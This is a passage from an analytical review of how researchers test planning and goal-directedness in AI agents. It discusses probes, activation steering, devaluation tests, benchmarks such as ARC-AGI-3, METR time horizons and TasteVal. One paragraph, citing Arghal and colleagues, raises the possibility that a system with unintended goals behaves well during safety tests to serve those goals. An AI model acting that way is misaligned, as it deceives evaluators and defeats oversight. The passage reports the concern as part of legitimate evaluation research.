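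Explicit requests and reminders can make a large difference. When the user asked for a warning in advance, without saying what should prompt it, GPT-4.1 went from 57 to 100 per cent on conversations like the one about the cello. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that models often forgot a formatting rule while working on other problems, and that a prominent heading and a closing reminder raised compliance to 90–100 per cent. However, the prompts with the reminder also left out one of the tasks, so the reminder may not account for all of the improvement.

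*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* describes a harness that keeps a list of unfinished intentions and has the model check at each step whether any is due. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on PM-Bench rose from 52 to 76 per cent. After each simulated day, Claude also received lessons drawn from its marked results, which makes the comparison less fair. GPT-4o improved from 48 to 70 per cent without this feedback.

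Forgetting was probably not the main problem. When the researchers deleted Claude's stored intentions at every new event, its score fell by only about two points, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the system. The harness also prompted Claude at every step to check whether something was due, so the score of 76 per cent does not measure how often Claude would remember to check without a prompt.

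## Whether success without cues shows deliberate planning

An agent that succeeds at an unfamiliar task without cues may have planned its moves, recognised the task as a disguised version of a familiar one, or reacted to each position as it came. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the familiar task in half of the renamed planning domains, and the robot controller AICON solves tower puzzles by reacting to each position. The score can be the same in all three cases, so researchers have looked for further evidence in agents' moves, in their written reasoning and inside the models.

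### What the moves can show

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) distinguishes agents by how they take future outcomes into account. A greedy agent picks whichever action scores best immediately. An agent with shallow lookahead simulates a few moves before it chooses. An agent that plans fully can also change an early choice because of something much later in the sequence.

Suppose an agent can see a whole map. Going left earns 3 points at once and nothing afterwards, while going right earns 1 point and, two moves later, another 10. The tester runs the task once like this and once without the 10 points. The agent's first move depends on how it chooses:

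| | With the distant 10 points | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent | Left | Left |
| Agent with a habit of going right | Right | Right |
| Agent that looks three moves ahead | Right | Left |

A change in the first move is better evidence of planning than a single correct choice, but it does not prove planning. AICON can respond to a distant goal without simulating the moves in between, and an agent that recognises the task may remember the correct answers to both versions.

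Looking around before acting is weaker evidence of deliberate planning. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tracks five models' actions over time in a task whose rules were only partly stated. The frontier models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps, then mainly moved. This looks more like planning than trial and error does, but exploring first can also be a routine learned in training.

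A written plan is also weak evidence, because an agent may not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes declaring a way of planning from carrying it out. An agent with a fixed plan should keep to its remaining steps even after an unexpected result. An agent that works sequentially may revise them, and one that searches should compare several options before choosing one. A tester can therefore check an agent's declaration by giving it an unexpected result and observing how it responds.

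### What the reasoning text shows

Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems that listed the facts in random order, so the model had to work out for itself which blocks formed a tower. They considered two explanations of how it found the shortest plans. The model may simulate the moves one by one, using its reasoning text as working memory. Or it may store the problem as a kind of map, in which blocks from the same tower lie close together, and find the right tower without tracing every link between blocks.

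The evidence for simulation is stronger. When the model succeeded, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, whether the problem had tall towers or many towers. At that rate, the 22-action problem described earlier would take about 1,030 tokens. Google releases only summaries of the model's reasoning, but the summary for this problem fits this explanation. The model listed every block above one target, starting with the block directly on top of it, did the same for the other target, and then wrote out the moves.

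A constant number of tokens per action also fits what Bohnet and colleagues call scripting, in which a model produces a fixed sequence, such as "unstack everything above the target", without tracking how each move changes the facts. A scripting model would still need more text for a longer plan. They think simulation is more likely, because the model has to detect when a covered block becomes free, but they cannot rule out a repeated pattern.

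When each tower held two target blocks, the model gave unnecessarily long plans, which suggests that it was following a script. These plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent too long, and the researchers suspect that the model fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. If it had been simulating alternatives, it should have found more of the shortcuts.

The evidence for a stored map is mostly indirect. Gemini finds the right blocks in a long, shuffled list more efficiently than simulation alone seems to explain. Earlier researchers had found map-like storage in other models, but only after training them on the graphs, whereas Gemini first received each problem in its prompt. Testing this explanation would require examining Gemini's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), which Bohnet and colleagues did not do. The two explanations are compatible,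 since a model could use a map to find a tower and simulation to clear it.

### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something, such as whether a move is legal, from a model's activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the answer, but this doesn't prove that the model uses it. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations.

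Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to look for plans in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model could see a whole maze and moved one square at a time. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from the model's activations before it began to reason, and 66.5 per cent of the time from its activations afterwards. For longer sequences, the earlier activations were more informative. The probe got the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent (0.25⁵) for random guesses.

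The researchers made each probe predict ten moves at once, so it could not build a route from its own earlier guesses. Larger probes were not consistently better, which suggests that the probes were not solving the mazes themselves. But random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because routes often continue in the same direction and a probe that had found only the first move could guess some of the others.

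Another probe reconstructed the model's internal map of the maze. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. Some apparent planning errors may therefore be mistakes about where things are, although a wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by chance.

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) shows that a model's activations can contain information about which moves are legal even when the model cannot put together a sequence that reaches the goal. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemma 2 on random sequences of legal Blocksworld moves, using the final state of each sequence as its goal. The model reached the goal in 97 per cent of new problems with three to five blocks, and probes of its activations could tell legal moves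 from illegal ones almost perfectly. With six to ten blocks, the probes still did well, but the model never reached the goal.

### Two planning abilities

Telling legal moves from illegal ones and finding a route to a goal may be separate abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models from three families on 1,040 questions about planning problems. None of the models had more than 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They answered directly, reasoned before answering, or searched while keeping notes in files.

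Some questions were about the next step, such as which actions are legal now. Others were about everything that could ever happen, such as which action can never become possible. In one delivery problem, a correct answer to the second kind was unloading a package from a plane at a place with no airport. A model instead named a flight between two airports that the plane could have made immediately.

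The statistical model that Huang and colleagues preferred treats a correct answer as the result of two abilities:

P(correct) = P(operational part succeeds) × P(structural part succeeds)

Operational reasoning means judging which actions are legal and what they change. Structural enumeration means working out which situations are reachable and what every route to the goal must include. If an agent succeeds at operational reasoning with probability 0.9 and at structural enumeration with probability 0.2, its chance of a correct answer is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Perfect operational reasoning would raise that chance only to 0.2.

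Larger models were much better at operational reasoning, and reasoning before answering also helped, but structural enumeration hardly changed. In a regression on the logarithm of model size, the coefficient was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for structural enumeration. A version with four abilities predicted unseen answers slightly better than the version with two, so the choice of two was partly for simplicity. Huang and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, which may not have the same weakness.

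The researchers then did part of the work for the models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 57 per cent by reasoning when it had to name facts that could or could not become true. It scored 70 per cent when the researchers supplied a complete list of reachable facts, but only 35 per cent when it had to write a program to find them. Irrelevant text of the same length did not help, and a misleading list made the model much worse. This suggests the model could use a list of possibilities but had trouble producing one. However, complete information did not help with facts that every plan must pass through, and it raised the score on impossible actions only from 7 to 10 per cent. The evidence for this explanation therefore comes mostly from one of the three kinds of structural question.

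Huang and colleagues also trained probes on the Qwen3.5 models' activations to judge whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66 per cent of the time and the models' own judgements 50 per cent. In 32 per cent of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. The models may have had the right answer without expressing it, but the probes had the advantage of training on labelled examples of this judgement.

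The probes and the models were both right in 34 per cent of cases (66 − 32), which is also close to the 33 per cent (0.66 × 0.50) expected if their successes were unrelated. These are averages over different kinds of question, so the relationship may be closer within some of them. But the probes did not predict which failures the researchers could correct by supplying complete information. The model recovered on 12 per cent of questions where only the probe had been right, and on 14 per cent where both had been wrong.

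### Changing the activations

Changing a model's activations is a better way to find out whether they affect its performance. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* describes such an experiment on QwQ-32B, the reasoning model whose success at renamed Blocksworld depended heavily on the choice of words. The researchers first tracked the activations for each action name as the model reasoned. Picking up a block is called "attack" in one vocabulary and "illuminate" in another.

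The activations for names with the same meaning became more alike as the model reasoned. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, typically when the model stopped examining individual actions and began combining them. The activations also came to resemble those for the ordinary names. The researchers conclude that the model works out what each action does, whatever its name. But a model that was gradually recognising Blocksworld might show the same pattern, even if it never mentioned the puzzle in its reasoning.

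QwQ's base model, which lacks QwQ's training in long reasoning, showed nearly the same change when it processed QwQ's text. The change therefore seems to come from processing a long discussion of the actions, and QwQ's advantage may be that it writes such a discussion on its own.

To test whether the change helps, the researchers steered the model by mixing activations from late in successful attempts into its early reasoning on new puzzles. The statistically significant average gains were only 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. With the "attack" vocabulary, accuracy rose by up to 11 points from 33 per cent, but this was the best result from four of the model's layers, or stages of processing, on about 100 puzzles, so luck probably accounts for part of it. When the researchers subtracted the late activations instead, accuracy was 2.9 points lower than when they subtracted activations for the wrong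 actions.

A smaller control experiment mixed in activations for the wrong action, such as "stack" in place of "pick up". This should have worsened the model's performance, and it did in the middle layers, but in later layers it helped about as much as mixing in the correct activations. At least some of the benefit therefore did not depend on matching each name with its meaning.

The interventions are modest evidence that QwQ's changing activations contribute to its success. They provide little evidence about whether it looks ahead, because working out what "attack" does is only preparation for planning. The written reasoning is more informative, because the researchers found that QwQ worked backwards from the goal, tried out actions, assembled a sequence and rebuilt it when it found a conflict.

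### Making the reward worthless

Animal researchers cannot read a rat's reasoning, so they developed a behavioural test, called outcome devaluation, for whether it acts to get a result. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat, for instance by letting it eat until it is full, and then gives it access to the lever again. The rat should stop pressing if it was doing so to get food, but carry on if it was pressing out of habit, because the lever still triggers the action. The lever gives no food during the test, so the rat cannot learn to stop by getting food it doesn't want.

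In Ye's office test, the tools stopped working but the result the agent wanted was still valuable. With devaluation, the action would still produce the same result, but that result is no longer worth anything.

One of Arghal and colleagues' maze experiments is close to a devaluation test. GPT-OSS-20B needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then made the key useless by removing the door. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. Some of the pickups may have been accidental, because the model collected the key by entering its square. It left the key alone in the other 83 per cent of runs, so it was not just following a routine of collecting keys. But its perfect score with the door in place could not have shown that it tended to move towards a useless key.

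A rat can pass a devaluation test just by connecting the lever with food and taking account of the food's current value, so passing doesn't prove that an agent can plan a long sequence. Researchers often model goal-directed action as planning and habit as learning from past rewards without a model of the world. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that this view of habits is disputed in newer accounts, which explain habits as the result of repetition.

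### A devaluation test for agents

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a version of the test for AI agents, to find out when an agent can help explain a psychiatric problem such as compulsive behaviour. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes after being told that these were worthless. They also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Their goal-directed control may be weak, or their habits may be too strong. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people through very long training and failed each time, which is some evidence against the habit explanation.

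The proposed experiment has five steps:

1. Train two identical copies of an agent with rewards, one briefly and one at length.
2. Make one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase without comment.
3. Test whether the agent still acts to get that outcome, without giving it any feedback.
4. Check whether it knows which outcome each response earns.
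5. Silence the internal link from the cue to the response, and test the agent again.

The two explanations make different predictions about an agent that keeps responding:

| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When it ignores the loss of value | After brief or long training | Only after long training |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Impaired | Intact |
| Effect of silencing the link | It still ignores the loss of value | It takes the loss into account |

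A language model might also produce either pattern because it has read about such experiments. Schulz and Scheuber give the example of a study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4's scores could therefore reflect either an anxiety-like state or a plausible continuation of the text.

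Schulz and Scheuber set three criteria for claiming that an agent shares a psychological process with people. Researchers should compare the agent with an identical copy that did not have the same experience. They should rule out other explanations, including extrapolation from text. The results should also match one theory's predictions where rival theories predict something different. None of the 43 published studies that Schulz and Scheuber reviewed met all three criteria.

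Researchers can check a trained agent for extrapolation by giving an untrained copy a written description of the training. If the copy then behaves like the trained agent, the description alone was enough to produce the behaviour. If the copy behaves differently, the result is informative only if the copy can use such descriptions in other tasks.

Nobody has run the full experiment. Its most informative step is silencing the link from cue to response, because the agent receives the same text before and after, so any change in its behaviour must come from the intervention. But this step requires separate components for habits and goals, which Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge researchers can rarely tell apart in current models.

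### When only results matter

Emami and colleagues' results give some support to the view that an employer needs to know only whether an agent does its work, not how. They trained one model on random moves, another on random sequences that never returned to an earlier position, and a third on plans from a conventional planning program. At the familiar sizes, the models reached 97, 99 and 100 per cent of their goals, respectively. With six blocks, they reached 0, 53 and 59 per cent. The probes for legal moves worked well on all three models and did not predict this difference. An employer who expected larger problems would have learned more by testing the agents on them.

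That works only when the employer can test the conditions that matter. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with goals its developers did not intend might behave well during a safety test because doing so serves those goals. More tests of the same kind might not reveal the problem, so evidence about how the system chooses its actions would be valuable, but probes cannot yet provide it reliably. When Arghal and colleagues altered GPT-OSS-20B's activations in single layers, at the places their probes had read, the model's moves did not change.

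## What these tests add to ordinary benchmarks

An evaluator who already has an agent's scores on ordinary benchmarks needs a reason to run another test. A test has incremental validity if adding it to the existing ones improves the prediction of something the evaluator cares about, such as how the agent will do in a new job. The new test must measure something relevant that the existing ones don't, even if it doesn't predict better than they do.

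The usual measure is the gain in R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a set of scores accounts for:

incremental validity = R²(ordinary and new tests) − R²(ordinary tests)

A no-cue test can predict agents' success in new jobs well and still add little to ordinary benchmarks, if the two sets of scores are closely correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success has a correlation of 0.80 with ordinary scores and 0.75 with no-cue scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The ordinary scores alone account for 0.80² = 64 per cent of the variation in success. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.86 with each other, adding the no-cue test raises this to only about 65.5 per cent. If their correlation is 0.50, adding it raises the total to about 80 per cent.

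### A general factor

The 0.86 in that example is a real figure. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, introduced a benchmark called NeuroCognition, which adapts three tests that psychologists use with people:

- Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the player works out the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid
- Spatial Working Memory, in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should not reopen a box that can't contain one
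- the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, with its unannounced changes of rule

Ten models took the tests, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their average NeuroCognition scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 ordinary benchmarks. With only ten models, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the result is compatible with either version of the invented example.

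Haznitrama and colleagues also analysed the scores of 156 models on ten ordinary benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Another benchmark of the same kind would probably add little information.

The factor may not be a single ability. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, because developers improve their training data, methods and model size together. Scores on two tests of unrelated skills would therefore correlate across a group of old and new models. Correlations between people's scores don't have this cause, because people aren't developed in successive versions.

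### Pictures and text

One part of NeuroCognition, Raven's matrices presented as pictures, did seem to measure something ordinary benchmarks don't. Scores on it correlated only 0.09 with those benchmarks, but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, the second set of coloured-grid puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as a sign that it tests abstract visual reasoning, which standard benchmarks often miss.

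The ARC-AGI-2 figure comes from six models, and its confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99. It also shows only that scores on one set of abstract puzzles predict scores on another. To have incremental validity, the picture test would have to predict performance on something other than abstract puzzles.

Difficulty with pictures may explain much of the difference from ordinary benchmarks. On one version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with only a picture and 0.99 when it also had a text description that added no new information. The format of the box search made no significant difference for people. With text alone, the best models matched or beat people on all three tests. This fits Firestone's warning about unfair formats, and it makes a low picture score poor evidence about reasoning or planning. The score might still be useful to an employer whose agents work from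 screenshots.

The comparison with people is rough. Eleven people did the box search and the card sorting, and nine did a text version of Raven's matrices. Those nine averaged about 44 per cent, whereas an earlier group averaged 81 per cent on a different set of items with pictures.

People and models also seemed to fail for different reasons. When the researchers showed people a record of their earlier moves in the box search, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, so forgetting had caused most of their errors. The models always had such a record, and several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Hints about which patterns to consider in Raven's matrices had no significant average effect on the models, so their difficulty probably wasn't in thinking of the right kind of pattern.

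### Rankings at one date

Comparing models of about the same age removes some of the correlation between test scores that comes from general progress. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models, all now old. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B did about equally well on two large collections of exam-style questions but very differently on several multi-turn word and picture games.

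Those games included Taboo and Wordle, neither of which is new, so the extra information came from interaction rather than novelty. Scores on a separate planning test were also more closely related to the exam scores than to the game scores. Momentè and colleagues had the models answer without written reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

ARC-AGI-3 has seldom allowed a good comparison of this kind. In March 2026 the leading models all scored under 1 per cent, so their order meant almost nothing. In July Claude Opus 5 was well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness, but a different harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. If a broad index ranked the two models in the opposite order, the discrepancy might reflect their abilities, or only how well they perform after losing their private reasoning.

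The December results have a similar problem. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in the standard harness, but two unrelated rankings of three models will agree one time in six. To measure incremental validity, an evaluator would need to test dozens of models, all released at about the same time, in the same harness and then record how well each did at later work.

### Predicting what comes next

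When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it claimed that its earlier tests had "predicted and tracked" major advances, from reasoning models to coding agents. Tracking an advance is easier than predicting one, because scores only have to rise when it arrives, as they did on many benchmarks when reasoning models appeared. Prediction requires results that give people more accurate expectations before the advance arrives.

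Low scores on ARC's early puzzles were good evidence that models lacked something, but not of what would supply it or when. The launch announcement gives no evidence for its claim. Supporting it would require showing that people who knew the ARC scores made better forecasts than people who knew only the ordinary benchmark scores.

The ARC-AGI-3 announcement presented AI that can explore and adapt in unfamiliar situations as the next step, without giving a date. GPT-6 Astra did this in the games about six months later. ARC Prize also expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency, but Astra overtook them.

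The launch score did not show how soon models would solve the games, partly because of how ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into points. Official tests stop an agent at five times the human baseline, so an agent that needs six times as many actions as people on every level scores zero. If it improves until it needs only as many actions as people, it scores 100 per cent. Improvement before the agent reaches the cut-off does not change its score, and most of the increase after that comes in a short burst. The change of harness made the rise even steeper.

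Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, as the ARC Prize Foundation believes happened with its earlier puzzles. Copying solutions would not have worked on the hidden games, but practice on small games could have taught the models a general routine for exploring new ones. Such a routine is useful, but it is also one reason a novelty test loses value as developers prepare for it.

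If every leading model scores near zero or near 100 per cent on a test, the test can't improve predictions about which of them will do better at work. In the provider harness, leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to near 100 per cent so quickly that evaluators had only a few months to use the test to make such predictions. It still separates models in the standard harness, where it partly measures note-taking.

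### The length of a task

The research non-profit METR uses a measure much closer to ordinary work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent itself may take much less time.

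To find the horizon, researchers fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a version in which p is the probability of success:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(human time)

Here α is higher for better agents, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β). With invented values of α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, and time in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The same agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 26 minutes.

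Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that, overall, how long a task takes people was a good guide to how difficult it was for AI. But among tasks that take people about two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

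METR does not try to remove cues from its tasks, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. This makes the comparison fairer, because the agent doesn't know the project either. But the people and the agent may still differ in how familiar they are with the type of task, since the agent's training may have included a great deal of similar code.

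Tasks at work are often messier than benchmark tasks. For instance, a mistake may be impossible to undo, or it may be hard to tell whether an action had any effect. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks did. METR's time horizons are therefore a better guide to clean tasks than to a typical job.

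Task length also leaves a lot unexplained about which tasks an agent fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If ratings of how unfamiliar each task was could predict which tasks it would always fail, they would have incremental validity over task length. METR publishes its raw data, so researchers could test this without building a new benchmark.

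METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this measure too has trouble with the strongest agents.

### New results in research

Realistic work sometimes includes problems that nobody has solved. In November 2026, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. The proof checker Lean has certified the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named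 after, wrote that human experts have gone through and understood it.

The system could not have retrieved this proof, because no earlier proof existed, though it may have recalled many of the methods it combined, as a mathematician would. The proof is therefore strong evidence against the view that AI systems succeed only at tasks whose solutions they have already seen, and no special novelty test was needed to show this. However, we can't infer much from a single success about how often such a system would succeed, and a benchmark with many problems is better for measuring that.

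The conjecture itself was a very strong cue in this task, because researchers had already found a question worth answering and stated exactly what a proof would have to establish.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a more systematic test of original work. It used eight new AI research problems, with no solutions online, to test how well a model could choose experiments and learn from the results. The model under test acted as the researcher, while a fixed second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

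Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits. For each problem, they compared the models with the best expert attempt. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was more efficient than the best experts, although the size of its lead is uncertain. It refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone made almost no difference.

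The apparent rate of progress depended heavily on the measure used. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023 and shows no acceleration. ARC-AGI-3's scoring method also affects how sudden the rise in its scores looks.

An agent's efficiency with one resource can also hide its waste of another. ARC Prize spent $18,817 running Astra at high reasoning effort on the hidden games, or about $342 a game, while it paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. A company deciding whether to use an agent for research would learn more from TasteVal's figure, because that figure comes from work like the company's own.

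These tasks differ in the cues they supply:

| | Goal | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Written instructions | An automatic check |
| Aaronson-Ambainis proof | An exact statement to prove | A valid proof |
| TasteVal | A fixed problem with instructions | A score after each submission |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Only that the player should win | The next level begins |

TasteVal involves novelty but also gives the model many cues. The model knows the problem, has data to work with and learns from each score whether its last idea helped. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that were easy to check and that gave quick feedback, and they acknowledge that this choice may overstate how much research AI can take over.

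### Work without a definite sign of success

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They have begun asking agents to carry out open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the leading agents' papers.

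Reviewers also reject many papers written by people, so a comparison group would make this result more informative. One round of tests can't show whether the gap is growing, but Kapoor and colleagues could find out by repeating the tests regularly, as they plan to do.

METR has found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an update in which METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

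Judging research proposals also seems difficult for models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. With so few pairs, the model's result is barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE scores a model by what experts prefer, not by how the research turns out. A model would therefore lose points for disagreeing with the experts even if it was right.

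Data from inside AI companies also suggest, though less directly, that agents do worse on messy work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80 per cent success, horizons based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam had to estimate the METR-based horizons from a different index of ability, but the difference would still be large even if the ratios were several times too high.

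The harder part for the models may be deciding what a good result would look like and when the work is finished, as it may have been for the frontal patients who struggled to plan a trip. Novelty does not explain the gap well. AI did well on the Aaronson-Ambainis proof and TasteVal's problems, which were new, but badly at designing an evaluation, which is familiar work with many published examples.

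Another explanation is how models are trained. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, is easiest to use where a program can check whether the model succeeded. Models have therefore had much more of this practice at mathematics and coding than at choosing a research question.

An open-ended test is more likely to measure something ordinary benchmarks don't, but it costs more and relies on people's judgement. To find out how much the lack of a stated measure of success matters, evaluators could give agents the same research problem twice, once with a numerical target and once with only a general question. The same experts would judge both sets of results without knowing which was which. If the agents did much better with the target, their difficulty would be in setting their own standard of success. If they did equally badly both times, the research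 itself would be too hard for them.
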